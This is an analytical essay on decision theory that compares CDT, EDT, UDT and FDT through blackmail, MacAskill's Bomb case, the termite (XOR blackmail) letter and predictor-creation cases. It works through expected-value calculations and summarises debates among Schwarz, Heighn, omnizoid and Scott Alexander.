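These averages don't depend on why someone refuses. Schwarz points out that you could also make a CDT agent resist blackmail by giving it different desires. If Donald were so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, refusing would be his best act as well as his best policy, and Stormy would have the same reason to leave him alone. In the one-dollar case, his pride would have to be worth more than $999,999 to him. The averages therefore show that being a refuser can be valuable, but not that an agent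 has to follow UDT or FDT to benefit.

### One in a googol of what?

In omnizoid's case, one in a googol is the chance that the person the blackmailer threatens is a refuser. To apply the inequality, you need the chance that a refuser gets threatened, compared with the chance that a payer does. The chance that a threatened person is a refuser can be small even if refusing gives you no protection.

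Suppose a town has 990,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, and a blackmailer threatens 1,000 people chosen at random. On average, he threatens one payer in 1,000 and one refuser in 1,000, so q and r are equal. About 990 of his victims will be payers and 10 will be refusers, so someone who looked only at the victims might wrongly conclude that he avoids refusers. If he demands $1 and threatens a $1,000,000 loss, the average payer loses a tenth of a cent and the average refuser loses $1,000.

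To get from one figure to the other, you need to know how common refusers are. If s is the share of victims who are refusers and f is the share of the whole population who are, then

r / q = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − f) / f]

In the town, s and f are both 1%, so the ratio is 1. Suppose 1% of the population are still refusers, but the blackmailer chooses so carefully that only one victim in a million is a refuser. The ratio falls to about one in 10,000. Being a refuser now protects you a lot, but not enough to justify risking $1,000,000 over a dollar. That risk would be justified only if no more than about one victim in 99 million were a refuser.

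In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn notes that omnizoid's description can be read two ways. On the reading Heighn prefers, the blackmailer runs your decision procedure to see whether you would pay, threatens you if you would, and gets it wrong once in a googol times. Heighn assumes that having your secrets exposed is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Someone who would pay is then almost certain to lose $1, while someone who would refuse has a one in a googol chance of losing $1,000,000, so Heighn concludes that an FDT agent is right to refuse.

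On the other reading, the blackmailer threatens everyone, and only one person in a googol refuses. Heighn concedes that an FDT agent would pay in that case. The inequality gives the same answer, since q and r are both 1 and refusing raises the loss from $1 to $1,000,000. Refusing because refusers are seldom threatened makes no sense when the blackmailer ignores the agent's policy.

Heighn's preferred reading differs slightly from omnizoid's story, in which the blackmailer threatens only one person a year and most payers never hear from him. In omnizoid's story, q is therefore tiny instead of almost 1, but this doesn't affect which policy is better, because the comparison depends only on the ratio of r to q.

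The one-in-a-googol figure also somewhat favours Heighn's reading. Suppose there are eight billion people and at least one is a refuser. If the chance that the next victim is a refuser is one in a googol, the formula makes r/q less than one in 10^90, far below what refusing requires even at $1 against $1,000,000. If the blackmailer picked people at random, omnizoid's figure would hold only if the chance that any given person is a refuser were also about one in a googol, so in a world with even a handful of refusers, he must be avoiding them.

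With less extreme numbers, the two readings are much easier to confuse. If 99% of a blackmailer's victims pay him, he might be an excellent judge of who will pay, or he might threaten people at random in a town where almost everyone pays. To tell which, you would have to find out how many refusers he has left alone.

### How an FDT agent comes to refuse

A UDT agent refuses a reliable blackmailer because it compares qD with rL directly. Yudkowsky and Soares show how an FDT agent reaches the same answer one decision at a time, after the threat has arrived. They use the mechanical blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein.

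A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information and cost each of them $1,000,000 unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so the threat can't be a bluff. She is a perfect predictor, and because she doesn't want to be incriminated, she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. When the program starts, it sends the agent a letter.

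CDT and EDT agents pay the blackmailer because, once the program is running, they lose $1,000 if they pay and $1,000,000 if they refuse. But both would pay to bind themselves to refuse if they could do so early enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. She has beliefs P about the world and a graph G showing what depends on what. After observing x, she takes the act a that maximises

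E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

V is her utility and E is its expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the "do" operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To apply it, Fiona sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it according to the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. The variable she sets stands for what her decision procedure returns when its input is x.

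A CDT agent maximises something similar, but it sets its physical act instead and conditions on having observed x. If x is the letter, every possibility the CDT agent considers therefore contains the letter. Fiona uses the observation only to determine which variable she sets, so she can give weight to a situation in which the letter never came.

In the mechanical blackmail case, Fiona's graph has one variable for what her procedure returns if she gets the letter and another for what it returns if she doesn't. The first determines what the blackmailer predicts. That prediction determines whether the letter arrives, and so which of the two outputs Fiona acts on.

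When the letter comes, Fiona selects the first variable and tries both values. If she sets it to "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment and starts the program, so she almost certainly loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", the blackmailer predicts refusal and never starts the program. She would lose $1,000,000 if a letter came, but the probability of a letter is close to zero in this hypothetical. The second hypothetical is better, so she refuses.

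Yudkowsky and Soares then make the blackmailer fallible, so that she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. If Fiona's policy is to pay, she always gets the letter and loses $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the letter 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average. She therefore refuses, even though she can tell from the letter that the prediction was wrong and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

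In the inequality, q is 1, r is 0.0009 and D/L is 0.001, so Fiona is just within the limit for refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares say she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but this looks like a misprint, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, which would raise the average cost to $1,100 and make paying the better choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fiona wouldn't want to switch to CDT for a day, even once she has the letter. She finds that if her procedure switched to CDT whenever a letter came, the blackmailer would predict the switch and threaten her more often. So she gives switching the same low value as paying.

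### Does the refuser have to refuse every time?

The blackmailer in this case has a lot to lose, so a policy between always paying and never paying might also deter her. Suppose an agent refuses each threat with probability 1% and pays otherwise. If the blackmailer starts the program, she gains $1,000 with probability 99% and loses $1,000,000 with probability 1%, so she loses $9,010 on average. If she understands this, she leaves the agent alone, as she would an agent who never pays.

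If the blackmailer starts the program by mistake, an agent who refuses 1% of the time loses $10,990 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for an agent who never pays. If this happens 0.09% of the time, the timeless expected loss is about $10 for the agent who refuses 1% of the time, $900 for never paying, and $1,000 for always paying.

Randomising works only if the blackmailer can estimate how likely the agent is to refuse and weighs that against her own losses. If she only predicts whether the agent will probably pay, she will almost always threaten an agent who pays 99 times in 100. That agent would lose about $10,990 on average, which is worse than under either pure policy. Randomising also does little to deter a blackmailer who has nothing to lose, because she will make the threat for any chance of getting the money. Never paying is therefore the best policy against someone who acts on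 a yes-or-no prediction and makes few enough mistakes, but an agent can sometimes do better against someone who calculates odds.

### Valuing a refusal that never happens

Schwarz has a technical objection to how Fiona values refusing. When she imagines refusing, she mostly imagines never getting the letter, where she has nothing to refuse. If the predictor is perfect, all the value of refusing comes from cases like this. Schwarz argues that these cases can't be what would happen if she refused, because it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse.

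He concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares should stop describing their theory as an answer to the question "what would happen if I did this?" and say instead that an agent evaluates an act by supposing that FDT returns that act for the problem it faces. He also wonders why they don't have the agent suppose, more simply, that it is the kind of agent that chooses that act in this problem. Such an agent could exist, so nobody would have to imagine a mathematical function returning something other than its actual output.

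The complaint also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT as well as to CDT. The theorem proves that any agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Schwarz replies that FDT breaks the first of these conditions. One problem is that the agent has to suppose something mathematically false, which arguably makes its probabilities incoherent. Blackmail shows a second, clearer problem. If Fiona supposes that FDT recommends refusing, then under that supposition she probably never gets a letter, and so never refuses.

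The second problem remains when the predictor is fallible. With an error rate of 0.09%, Fiona gets the letter and refuses in only 0.09% of the cases her supposition covers, and nobody threatens her in the other 99.91%.

Schwarz seems right about both the wording and the theorem, but neither point changes which policy has the higher timeless expected utility. The value of a policy often comes mostly from situations where the agent never has to act on it. For example, a shop's policy of prosecuting every thief may save it money mainly by deterring theft, and the owner can calculate the savings without imagining prosecutions on days when nobody steals. If Fiona adopts Schwarz's simpler supposition, that she is the kind of agent who refuses, she still compares a loss of $1,000 with one of $900.

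The complaint has more force against the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result. They present FDT as a way of choosing an act, but the $900 is the average loss of an agent with Fiona's policy, including all the times when no letter comes. Now that she has the letter, she can expect to lose $1,000,000 by refusing. Schwarz objects to letting the average decide what she does once the letter has arrived.

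## The bomb note and the termite letter

Fiona refuses the blackmailer knowing that it will cost her $1,000,000. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes a case he calls Bomb, which has no blackmailer but puts an FDT agent in a worse position.

You must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and you have to pay $100 to take it. The Left box is free, but it has a live bomb in it, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing in it. She made one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. She left you a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

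You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again, so taking Left can't deter anyone or improve your reputation. MacAskill points out that CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. He says an FDT agent takes Left even though it knows it will burn.

### What the two policies cost

Suppose you value your life at $10 million. If your policy is to take Left, the predictor puts a bomb there only by mistake, with probability 10^-24. The policy's expected cost is 10^-24 × $10,000,000, or 10^-17 dollars. Always taking Right costs $100. Heighn, who defends taking Left, notes that Right is the better policy only if you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion (10^26 dollars).

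The comparison works much as it did with blackmail, with $100 as the demand and your life, valued at $10,000,000, as the threatened loss. Always taking Left is better if the predictor's error rate is below $100 / $10,000,000, or one in 100,000. The error rate of MacAskill's predictor is ten billion billion times lower than this threshold. Even if she made one mistake in a million, always taking Left would cost $10 on average, compared with $100 for always taking Right.

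Judged before the prediction, the policy of taking Left isn't reckless. People accept far larger risks of death to save far less than $100, for example when they drive across town to a cheaper shop. The hard part is sticking to the policy once you have read the note.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill argues that taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that if you are certain what state the world is in and how much utility each option would give you, you should choose the option with the most utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this. Expected utility is for handling uncertainty, and here there isn't any. You know that taking Left means burning to death and that taking Right means losing $100, so you should take Right.

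One could reply that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that you give a fact a probability of 1 if it is part of your evidence, so whether you can be certain depends on what counts as evidence. He adds that he could state a very similar principle for people who are only nearly certain.

Guaranteed Payoffs is a special case of maximising act expected utility. When you know from your observations what each act would lead to, every probability in the sum is 0 or 1, and the act with the highest expected utility is the one with the best outcome. CDT and EDT agents therefore never violate the principle. An agent that maximises timeless expected utility violates it whenever the best policy involves a sacrifice whose outcome the agent already knows. Leaving $1,000 next to a visible million is a violation, and so is paying Omega after the coin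 has landed tails.

If you care only about money and survival, paying Parfit's driver once you are safe in the city also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Anyone who thinks a purely selfish passenger should pay has therefore rejected the principle and needs another reason to object to taking Left. Supporters of FDT reject it too, so citing it won't persuade them, though the case itself might. MacAskill considers FDT's answer to Bomb much less plausible than even the worst answers that CDT and EDT give elsewhere.

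Some of that implausibility comes from how terrible the loss is. Suppose the Left box holds a $110 fine instead of a bomb, and everything else stays the same. Once you have read the note, taking Left costs you $10 more than taking Right. This violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly, but accepting a $10 loss doesn't seem crazy when the policy almost always saves you $100. Someone who objects to taking Left only when it holds a bomb is probably reacting to the size of the loss rather than the principle.

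### Heighn's defence

Heighn argues that you make the decision twice, once yourself and once in the predictor's simulation of you. Whether she put the bomb in the box depended on the simulated decision, so the fact that it is already there is no objection to the argument. Heighn adds that if Guaranteed Payoffs applies anywhere, it should apply to the simulated decision, where choosing Left almost guarantees that you live and pay nothing.

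This applies the principle while the predictor is running her simulation, when the outcome isn't yet certain because she still has a one in a trillion trillion chance of getting it wrong. The principle doesn't apply at that point. Judging Left to be better then requires weighing a tiny chance of death against $100, which repeats the timeless calculation. Heighn explains well why a person would want to be someone who takes Left, but MacAskill asks about someone who knows that the prediction went wrong.

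Heighn's earlier post, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, quotes a forum member, Vaniver, who says that judging FDT by Bomb is like calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it. Their choice should be judged by what they knew when they boarded. That is a fair defence of the policy, since almost everyone who follows it keeps both their life and their $100. But the passengers didn't know their plane would crash, while the person in Bomb is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and can still pay $100 to stay off it.

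### What the predictor must have simulated

MacAskill writes only that the predictor ran a simulation of you and saw what it did. He doesn't specify whether the simulated you had read the note, and the best policy depends on that. The predictor can't write a truthful note about her prediction until the simulation has finished, but to learn how you will choose after reading the note, she needs the simulated you to read it during the simulation.

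Suppose she simulated you without a note. She planted the bomb and wrote the note if the simulation took Right, and did neither if it took Left. The note is then true, but she never considered how you would respond to it, so your response has no connection with what is in the box. Your best policy is to take Left unless you find a note about a bomb. The simulated you finds no note and takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the box empty and you pay nothing. If she makes a mistake, you read the note, take Right and pay $100. This policy costs 10^-22 dollars on average, 100,000 times less than always taking Left. An FDT agent would follow it, so on reading the note it would take Right, as CDT and EDT agents do.

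Now suppose the box is closed, and she wrote the note in advance, simulated you reading it, and then planted the bomb or didn't, leaving the note in place either way. She has predicted the choice you actually face. But you would find the same note whether or not there was a bomb, so you learn nothing from it. If you are someone who takes Left, the box is almost certainly empty and the note is false. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because you don't know what is in the box. An EDT agent takes Left as well, since doing so is excellent evidence that there is no bomb.

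To leave a note that is informative and also concerns the choice you face, she has to ask which box you would take after reading a note about a bomb. She plants the bomb and leaves the note if and only if the answer is Right. This is the version in which an FDT agent knowingly takes the box with the bomb.

The table gives the expected cost of each policy, again with a life valued at $10 million.

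| Policy | She simulated you without a note | She left the same note whatever you would do | She asked what you would do on reading the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| always take Left | 10^-17 dollars | 10^-17 dollars | 10^-17 dollars |
| take Left unless you find a note about a bomb | 10^-22 dollars | $100 | $100 |
| always take Right | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| take Left only if you find a note about a bomb | $10,000,000 | 10^-17 dollars | $100 |

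Many people new to the case suggest the policy "Take Left unless you find a note about a bomb." It is the best policy if the predictor simulated you without a note. But if she simulated you reading one, the exception leads her to plant the bomb, and the policy costs as much as always taking Right.

MacAskill's objection still holds despite this ambiguity, because he can stipulate that she asked the hypothetical question. Some later versions of the case do so by having the predictor work out what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Bomb then has nearly the same structure as blackmail. Someone who would pay $100 on reading the note is almost certain to find such a note, while someone who wouldn't pay has a 10^-24 chance of finding one. The main difference is that a blackmailer wants the money, whereas this predictor is dead and gains nothing from anyone's choice.

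Since the boxes are open, you could presumably see the bomb without any note. This changes little, because you would then have to ask whether the simulated you had seen a bomb rather than whether it had read the note.

A commenter on Heighn's debate with omnizoid also noticed that the predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a CDT agent loses $100. If she predicts Right and plants the bomb in Left, the agent takes Right and pays $100. If she predicts Left and leaves that box empty, the agent takes Left and pays nothing. Both predictions would be correct, and a kind predictor would make the second.

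A contrary agent, which takes Left only if it sees a bomb there, raises the opposite problem. If the predictor expects Right and plants the bomb, the agent takes Left, and if she expects Left and plants nothing, it takes Right. Nobody could predict this agent's actual choice with an error rate of 10^-24 while letting it see whether there is a bomb. But the hypothetical question has a definite answer for both the contrary agent and the CDT agent, which is another reason to read the case that way.

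### Doubts about the scene and the note

In the comments on Heighn's earlier post, one participant argued that people disagree about Bomb partly because they are reading different problems. Most readers assume the scene really happens. Readers used to updateless theories see a question about what an agent would do if it made certain observations, and the answer affects whether anyone ever makes them. If the agent would take Left, the scene almost certainly happens only in the predictor's imagination.

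Another participant found this incoherent, arguing that anything happening to you is real by definition. The first participant replied that seeing something happen doesn't make it certain that it is happening. A predictor can work out how you would respond to seeing something that never happens, and your reasoning in her model would be the same as if you had really seen it.

This probably explains why the two sides so often talk past each other. If you suspect that you are the simulation, you have a reason to take Left, because doing so would save the real you $100. But MacAskill stipulates that you are certain of what your choice will cause, so you can't also suspect that the scene is imaginary.

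You could doubt the note instead. Another commenter on Heighn's debate post thought a lying note was much more probable than a mistake by a predictor this good. The effect of this doubt depends on how often she lies. Suppose that when she correctly predicts Left, and so plants no bomb, she still leaves the note one time in a billion. People who take Left then find a false note about 10^15 times as often as a true one. If you read the note and take Left, your chance of burning is about 10^-15, and the expected cost is a millionth of a cent.

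An EDT agent with these beliefs takes Left, because taking Left would be very strong evidence that the note was false. A CDT agent that expects itself to take Right is almost sure that the bomb is in Left, so it pays. MacAskill's claim that EDT agents take Right therefore holds only if they trust the note almost completely. With a life worth $10 million, an EDT agent takes Left once the chance of a false note exceeds roughly 10^-19.

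These figures also make it harder to restate Guaranteed Payoffs in terms of near certainty, as MacAskill suggests doing. If you already know you are someone who takes Left, you can be 99% sure there is a bomb only if false notes are about a hundred times rarer than the predictor's mistakes, which happen once in a trillion trillion predictions. If you have no idea which box you will take, you can easily become nearly certain there is a bomb, because the note is also strong evidence that you will take Right.

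Someone replied to the commenter that the note may well be false in practice, but that the case is hypothetical and the argument for FDT doesn't rely on doubting the note. That seems right, since the dispute is about what to do if you know the bomb is there. It is still fair to ask whether anyone could ever know that a predictor's error rate was 10^-24.

### The termite letter

In Bomb and blackmail, an agent that would refuse to pay is much less likely to face the harm. A refuser can also benefit when the message depends on a prediction but the harm doesn't.

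Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the homeowner would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner is going to pay. In the letter, she truthfully explains this rule.

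People usually call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The name is a little misleading, since the predictor doesn't threaten to do anything. Levinstein and Soares (2020) use it as a counterexample to EDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

Assume that the predictor is perfect and that the chance of termites is 1%. A payer gets the letter only when her house is free of termites, and a refuser gets it only when her house has them.

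| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Timeless expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuser | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Refusing is the better policy by $990, which is the $1,000 demand multiplied by the 99% chance that a payer receives a letter. The termites cost each agent $10,000 on average.

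In a hypothetical population of 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, about 100 houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers whose houses are fine and collects $9.9 million from them. She writes to only the 100 refusers whose houses have termites, and they learn about the termites without paying her anything.

The earlier inequality for blackmail doesn't apply here because it assumes that only people who receive a threat and refuse suffer the large loss. Payers get a letter 99% of the time and refusers 1% of the time, so the inequality would compare a payer's expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 with a refuser's expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and favour paying. But in the termite case, payers suffer the large loss just as often as refusers, only without a letter. A homeowner who refuses to pay prevents letters when her house is fine, but has no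 effect on the termites.

### Why an EDT agent pays

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because it treats each act as evidence of whether the house has termites. The predictor is honest and never wrong, so if the agent pays, the house has no termites and the agent loses $1,000. If it refuses, the house has termites and the agent loses $1,000,000.

Because this reasoning does not depend on the original chance of termites, an EDT agent would pay even if the rumour had only a one in a billion chance of being true. It would also pay any sum below $1,000,000. If the predictor asked for $999,000, payers would lose $999,010 on average, while refusers would still lose $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who can predict an EDT agent well can reliably take its money by sending it carefully chosen good news.

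Before the predictor gets involved, the same agent can see that refusing is better. Committing to refuse at that stage is no evidence about termites and saves $990 on average, so the agent would pay up to $990 to bind itself. A UDT agent doesn't need to bind itself, because even after reading the letter it compares the expected losses of the two policies, $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing.

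Soares and Fallenstein wrote an earlier version about an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read the agent's source code and is known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. She asks for $100 million under the same exactly-one-of-two rule. An EDT agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. Paying costs $100.2 million on average as a policy, whereas refusing costs $600,000, the expected loss from the scandal.

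Philosophers have proposed several ways to stop EDT agents from mistaking evidence for influence. Ellery Eells argued that an agent often knows enough about its own inclinations that its act gives it no further evidence. Suppose a hidden condition causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. Once you have noticed the urge, you learn nothing more about the condition by smoking. Richard Jeffrey suggested that an agent should choose only acts it would still favour if it assumed it had already decided on them.

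Yudkowsky and Soares say neither proposal helps with the termite letter. The homeowner can know her own mind perfectly and still pay. If she is fairly sure she will pay, she is also fairly sure her house is fine, but when she considers refusing, she has to suppose it has termites. She also still favours paying if she assumes she has decided to pay. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, because then she can't condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares endorse James Joyce's complaint that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if an EDT agent needs someone else to identify the best act and convince it that it will choose that act.

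### Why CDT and FDT agents refuse

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, though they imagine different hypotheticals when they consider paying. A CDT agent reasons that paying won't affect whether there are termites, so paying would leave it $1,000 worse off whatever probability it gives to termites after reading the letter.

An FDT agent expects to lose $10,990 if its procedure returns "pay" in response to the letter and $10,000 if it returns "refuse". These match the average losses for the two policies. The chance of termites is 1% either way, because the termites don't depend on the agent's procedure.

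Suppose both agents have refused, and their houses turn out to have termites. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking each what would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent answers that it would still have got the letter and had termites, and would also have lost $1,000. In that scenario, a predictor who is never wrong has made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that it would still have had termites but no letter would have come. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first answer shows what is wrong with CDT. They may be right, but the CDT agent still makes the right choice here, so the termite letter is a reason to prefer FDT to EDT but not to CDT.

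Unlike Bomb, the termite case also requires no sacrifice from a refuser. Once she has read the letter, the damage is the same whether or not she pays, so refusing saves her $1,000. Refusing is therefore both her best policy and her best causal choice.

Refusing is better however accurate the predictor is, because the homeowner gets nothing for her $1,000. If the predictor is wrong 10% of the time, payers lose about $10,892 on average and refusers still lose $10,000. An EDT agent would pay even this predictor. Given the letter, it puts the chance of termites at about 0.1% if it pays and 8.3% if it refuses, a difference of about $82,000 in expected damage. It would pay whenever the predictor was right more than about 51% of the time.

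The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT leads to an irrational policy of managing the news, in which people choose acts because they would be glad to learn they had done them. He had Newcomb's problem in mind. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with his complaint but think he chose the wrong example, because FDT agents also take one box without managing the news. The termite letter is a cleaner test because FDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay for good news. MIRI similarly recommended the case because it shows exactly where EDT goes wrong.

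An EDT agent could answer that among people who get the letter, every payer loses $1,000 and every refuser loses $1,000,000. MacAskill can make a similar comparison in Bomb, where everyone who reads the note and takes Right survives, and everyone who takes Left burns. But payers who get the letter do better only because the predictor sends it to payers whose homes have no termites and to refusers whose homes do. In Bomb, people burn because they took Left. A CDT agent can therefore consistently dismiss the comparison between homeowners and accept the one in Bomb, while an FDT agent has to explain why neither should guide its choice.

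## Being created only if you would pay

A blackmailer who predicts well leaves people alone if they would refuse to pay, so refusing can be the better policy. But a predictor can also reserve a benefit for people who would pay, as Parfit's driver does when she rescues only those who will pay her. In 2023, omnizoid put a much harsher case of this kind to Scott Alexander during an argument about blackmail.

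A demon tends to create people who will cut off their own legs once they exist. Existing is still very good for them, and cutting off their legs benefits nobody. The demon has created you. omnizoid thinks you clearly have no reason to cut off your legs.

"Tends to create" is as ambiguous as the googol figure, because it doesn't specify whether the demon responds to your disposition. Heighn gave a more exact version in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*. The demon predicts almost perfectly whether people would cut off their legs, and it creates only those it expects to do so. You would rather exist with legs than without them, but you would prefer either to not existing. omnizoid accepted this version in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*.

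In a variant from 2026, the predictor wakes you instead of creating you. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking up, you would cut off your leg, painfully and for no benefit. He wakes you only if he expects you to do it, and waking up is very good for you. The thirty years have now passed, and you have to decide whether to cut off your leg.

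### What each policy is worth

Here, a payer is someone disposed to go through with the injury. Let V be the value of existing (or being awake) uninjured, c the amount by which the injury reduces that value, and p the chance that the predictor is right about you, whether or not you are a payer. Never existing, or never waking, has value zero.

A payer's timeless expected utility is p(V − c), and a refuser's is (1 − p)V. Paying is the better policy when

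c / V < (2p − 1) / p

At p = 0.999 the limit is about 0.999, so paying is better unless the injury destroys more than about 99.9% of the value of being awake. Suppose V is $10 million and losing a leg is as bad as losing $1 million. A payer's expected value is then 0.999 × $9,000,000 = $8,991,000, and a refuser's is 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000. Even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time, paying is the better policy for any injury less bad than losing a third of V.

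Never paying therefore does much worse than paying in this case. The policy with the highest timeless expected utility is to refuse people who target payers and pay people who reward payers.

The sacrifice is also much more common than in Bomb. Someone who always takes the Left box almost never burns, but 99.9% of payers in the waking case wake up and later lose a leg. Their defenders therefore have to argue that thirty years awake and whatever comes afterwards are worth losing a leg for, since they can't argue that the loss is rare.

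CDT and EDT agents keep their legs, because they already exist and their choice neither changes that nor gives them any evidence about it. A UDT agent cuts them off. An FDT agent does so if the prediction depends on its decision procedure, but not if the demon relies on something merely correlated with cutting off one's legs, such as a gene. Heighn complained that omnizoid did not specify in the original story what the prediction was based on.

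### Alexander and omnizoid on the demon

Alexander first answered that he would endorse cutting off his legs if the demon would create him only on that condition. He added that the demon wouldn't have to be omniscient. If it could read the forum where he and omnizoid were arguing, it would create him and not omnizoid, and he would be better off. What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they would do. But predicting with a 60% success rate can be enough, so a demon that relied on forum posts might still make cutting off your legs the better policy.

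omnizoid agreed that Alexander had the better disposition, but held that decision theory is about acts, not kinds of agent. Alexander thought he could bind himself by resolving now to keep his side of such bargains, and that his sense of honour would hold him to it. He also admitted to a superstitious feeling that he would wink out of existence if he kept his legs. He took this to be false, but useful to believe. As with Omega, a resolution like that helps only people who hear of the demon before it makes its prediction.

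Alexander then argued that the story contradicts itself. It assumes that the demon is always right and also that you are in a perfect position to betray it, and anything follows from a contradiction. The demon would never have created omnizoid, he said, so it doesn't matter what omnizoid thinks he would do. A real demon of this kind would create people who wanted to lose their legs, along with people like Alexander and Yudkowsky.

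Alexander's objection is correct about an infallible demon, since nobody it creates ever keeps their legs. But the contradiction arises only if we assume that the created person refuses. Someone who exists and hasn't decided yet can still sensibly ask what to do. If the objection ruled out that question, it would also rule out asking whether to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when you can see the million.

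omnizoid replied that the demon could be almost infallible and make a mistake once in a million times. That removes the contradiction. It does nothing for refusing as a policy, because paying is still better unless the injury costs more than about 99.9999% of V. But omnizoid wasn't defending the policy. He only needed it to be possible for a refuser to exist and face the choice.

Alexander answered that 999,999 of every million people the demon created would give up their legs. The remaining one could notice that they were the demon's rare mistake and keep their legs, but being that exception is a matter of luck and isn't a strategy that generally wins.

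He is right that a refuser has almost no chance of existing. His count of the created people is less secure, because it depends on how many possible people would cut off their legs. Suppose only one in a million would, and the demon misjudges each type one time in a million. For every million possible people, it then creates about one payer and one refuser. About half the people it creates would be refusers, even though each refuser had only a one in a million chance of existing.

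The lottery comparison also leaves omnizoid's question open. Buying a ticket may be foolish, but someone holding a winning ticket should still cash it in, and the lucky exception in Alexander's example keeps their legs. omnizoid later used this case against Heighn, noting that a CDT agent the demon creates by luck ends up with more legs than the FDT agents. By this stage the two sides agree about both averages. Alexander has shown that refusing is a bad policy, and omnizoid has shown that a created person gains nothing by paying.

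Heighn tried to close the gap by reusing the argument from Bomb that you also make the choice in the predictor's head. omnizoid answered that you make decisions only after you exist, and by then you are certain to exist. In *the omnizoid heighn fdt debate 5*, Heighn replied that if the predictor runs your procedure, your decision also happens before you exist. This explains how an FDT agent decides to pay, but the earlier computation is over by the time the created person picks up the saw.

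A commenter on omnizoid's post suggested that the underlying disagreement is about whether you can be wrong about your own existence. If you might be a simulation and you care about the real version of yourself, you have an ordinary causal reason to pay, as with Omega. But omnizoid's case stipulates that you are certain you're real.

### A father who followed FDT

Schwarz had earlier described a case called Procreation, in which your father takes the demon's place. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, your father probably wouldn't have had any, so FDT recommends having them.

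*Defending Functional Decision Theory* assigns a value of $1,000,000 to a childless life in this case and $100,000 to a life with children. You exist with probability 0.99 if FDT recommends having children and 0.01 if it doesn't. An FDT agent therefore values having children at $99,000 and remaining childless at $10,000.

But the father isn't predicting anything. If he follows FDT, he has children 99% of the time whatever his son would later do. An engineer designing the son should therefore make him disposed to remain childless, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, compared with 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 for a son disposed to have children. With the demon, the same engineer would build a payer, because the demon responds to the disposition of the person it creates.

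The engineer's calculation changes the son and holds the father fixed, whereas an FDT agent supposes that FDT itself gives a different answer, which changes the father too. Schwarz emphasises that FDT here considers more than the effects of the agent's own disposition. He says he can't find even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation, and on these numbers he seems right.

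Heighn replies that the problem punishes people for following FDT rather than for what they decide. To show how easy it is to construct such a problem, Heighn describes a version in which the father followed CDT, and claims that FDT sons then live happily without children while CDT sons don't exist. This mirror image fails because a CDT father would probably have no children at all, so his FDT son is as unlikely to exist as his CDT son.

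Heighn's amended version, which is better, stipulates that your father followed the same decision theory as you. FDT agents then have children and live miserably, for an average payoff of $99,000, while CDT agents remain childless and so almost never exist, for an average of $10,000. This has the same structure as the demon case, with V at $1,000,000 and c at $900,000. The result depends heavily on how closely fathers' and sons' choices match. If they made the same choice only 90% of the time, having children would be worth $90,000 and remaining childless $100,000, so the childless policy would be better.

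A commenter on Schwarz's post raised another difficulty. Your father had your reason for having children only if his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Any ancestor whose father hadn't faced it lacked that reason. Schwarz's cases allow for error, so an ancestor could have had a child by mistake. But unless the line goes back forever, some ancestor must also have wrongly believed that his father faced the same choice.

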